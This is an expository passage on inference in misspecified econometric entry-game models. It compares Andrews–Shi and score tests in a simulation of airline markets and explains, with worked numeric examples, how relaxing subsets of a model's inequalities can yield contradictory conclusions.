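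A simulation study tested the approach in airline markets where an omitted variable makes competition more harmful on some routes. No payoffs are consistent with these data, so the study recorded how often each test rejected a best-fitting candidate.

| Extra harm from the omitted variable | Andrews–Shi test | Score test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 2% |

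These rejections by the Andrews–Shi test are correct if the analyst wants only payoffs that could have produced the data exactly. But in the first two rows, the test usually accepts the candidate, so the confidence set is usually not empty. It is smaller than it should be if the analyst wants the best-fitting payoffs, and the analyst could mistake its small size for precision. A separate test of the model detected the error in less than 8% of samples in these two cases, even though it was given the selection rule.

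Confidence sets based on the score test reliably cover the best-fitting payoffs, but these may not be the true payoffs. Kaido and Molinari argue that models are only approximations, so the best-fitting values are often what researchers estimate in practice. That defence is reasonable if the model is close to the truth. If it isn't, a confidence set can accurately cover the best-fitting values and still be wrong about how much competition lowers payoffs.

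Using fewer of the model's implications does not solve the problem either. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Kédagni, Li and Mourifié, 2020) shows that an outer region, which researchers often treat as a safe substitute for the consistent set, can fail badly when the model is wrong. Under fairly general conditions, if the data refute a model described by Artstein inequalities, there are two subsets of those inequalities such that each is satisfied by some payoffs but no payoffs satisfy both.

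In the entry game with uniform shifters and pure strategies, suppose both firms enter together in 49% of markets, firm 1 alone enters 45%, and firm 2 alone enters 6%. Two researchers both assume, wrongly, that competition hurts the firms equally, so that θ₁ = θ₂ = t. The first uses only the frequency of joint entry, which gives (1 + t)² = 0.49, or t = −0.3. The second uses only the frequency with which firm 1 enters alone. That frequency can be at most −t, so t must be −0.45 or lower.

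Both results look informative, but they contradict each other, and each researcher would have to check the other's inequality to discover this. Dropping the assumption of equal effects resolves the conflict, since θ = (−0.1, −0.456) fits all three frequencies.

A similar problem arises in the Andrews–Shi procedure if the analyst uses only a few weighting functions g. Suppose markets in the north imply that a parameter is between 1 and 2, while markets in the south imply that it is between 3 and 4. If the model assumes the parameter is the same everywhere, the model is wrong. But giving the north a weight of 75% produces a range from 1.5 to 2.5, and giving it 25% produces a range from 2.5 to 3.5. An analyst who used just these two weightings would conclude that the parameter is exactly 2.5, the only value in both ranges. Other pairs of weightings would give any other value between 2 and 3.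 Kédagni and colleagues therefore stress that the number of weighting functions has to grow with the sample, as Andrews and Shi's theory requires.

When the data refute a model, Kédagni and colleagues suggest considering every way of dropping just enough restrictions to make the rest compatible with the data, then combining the parameter values from all these weaker models. For example, suppose one assumption implies a value between 1 and 2, another between 3 and 4, and a third between 0 and 5. The third is compatible with either of the others, so the combined set contains the values from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. An analyst can still conclude that the parameter is positive, because this holds in every weaker model, but not that it is above 2.5.
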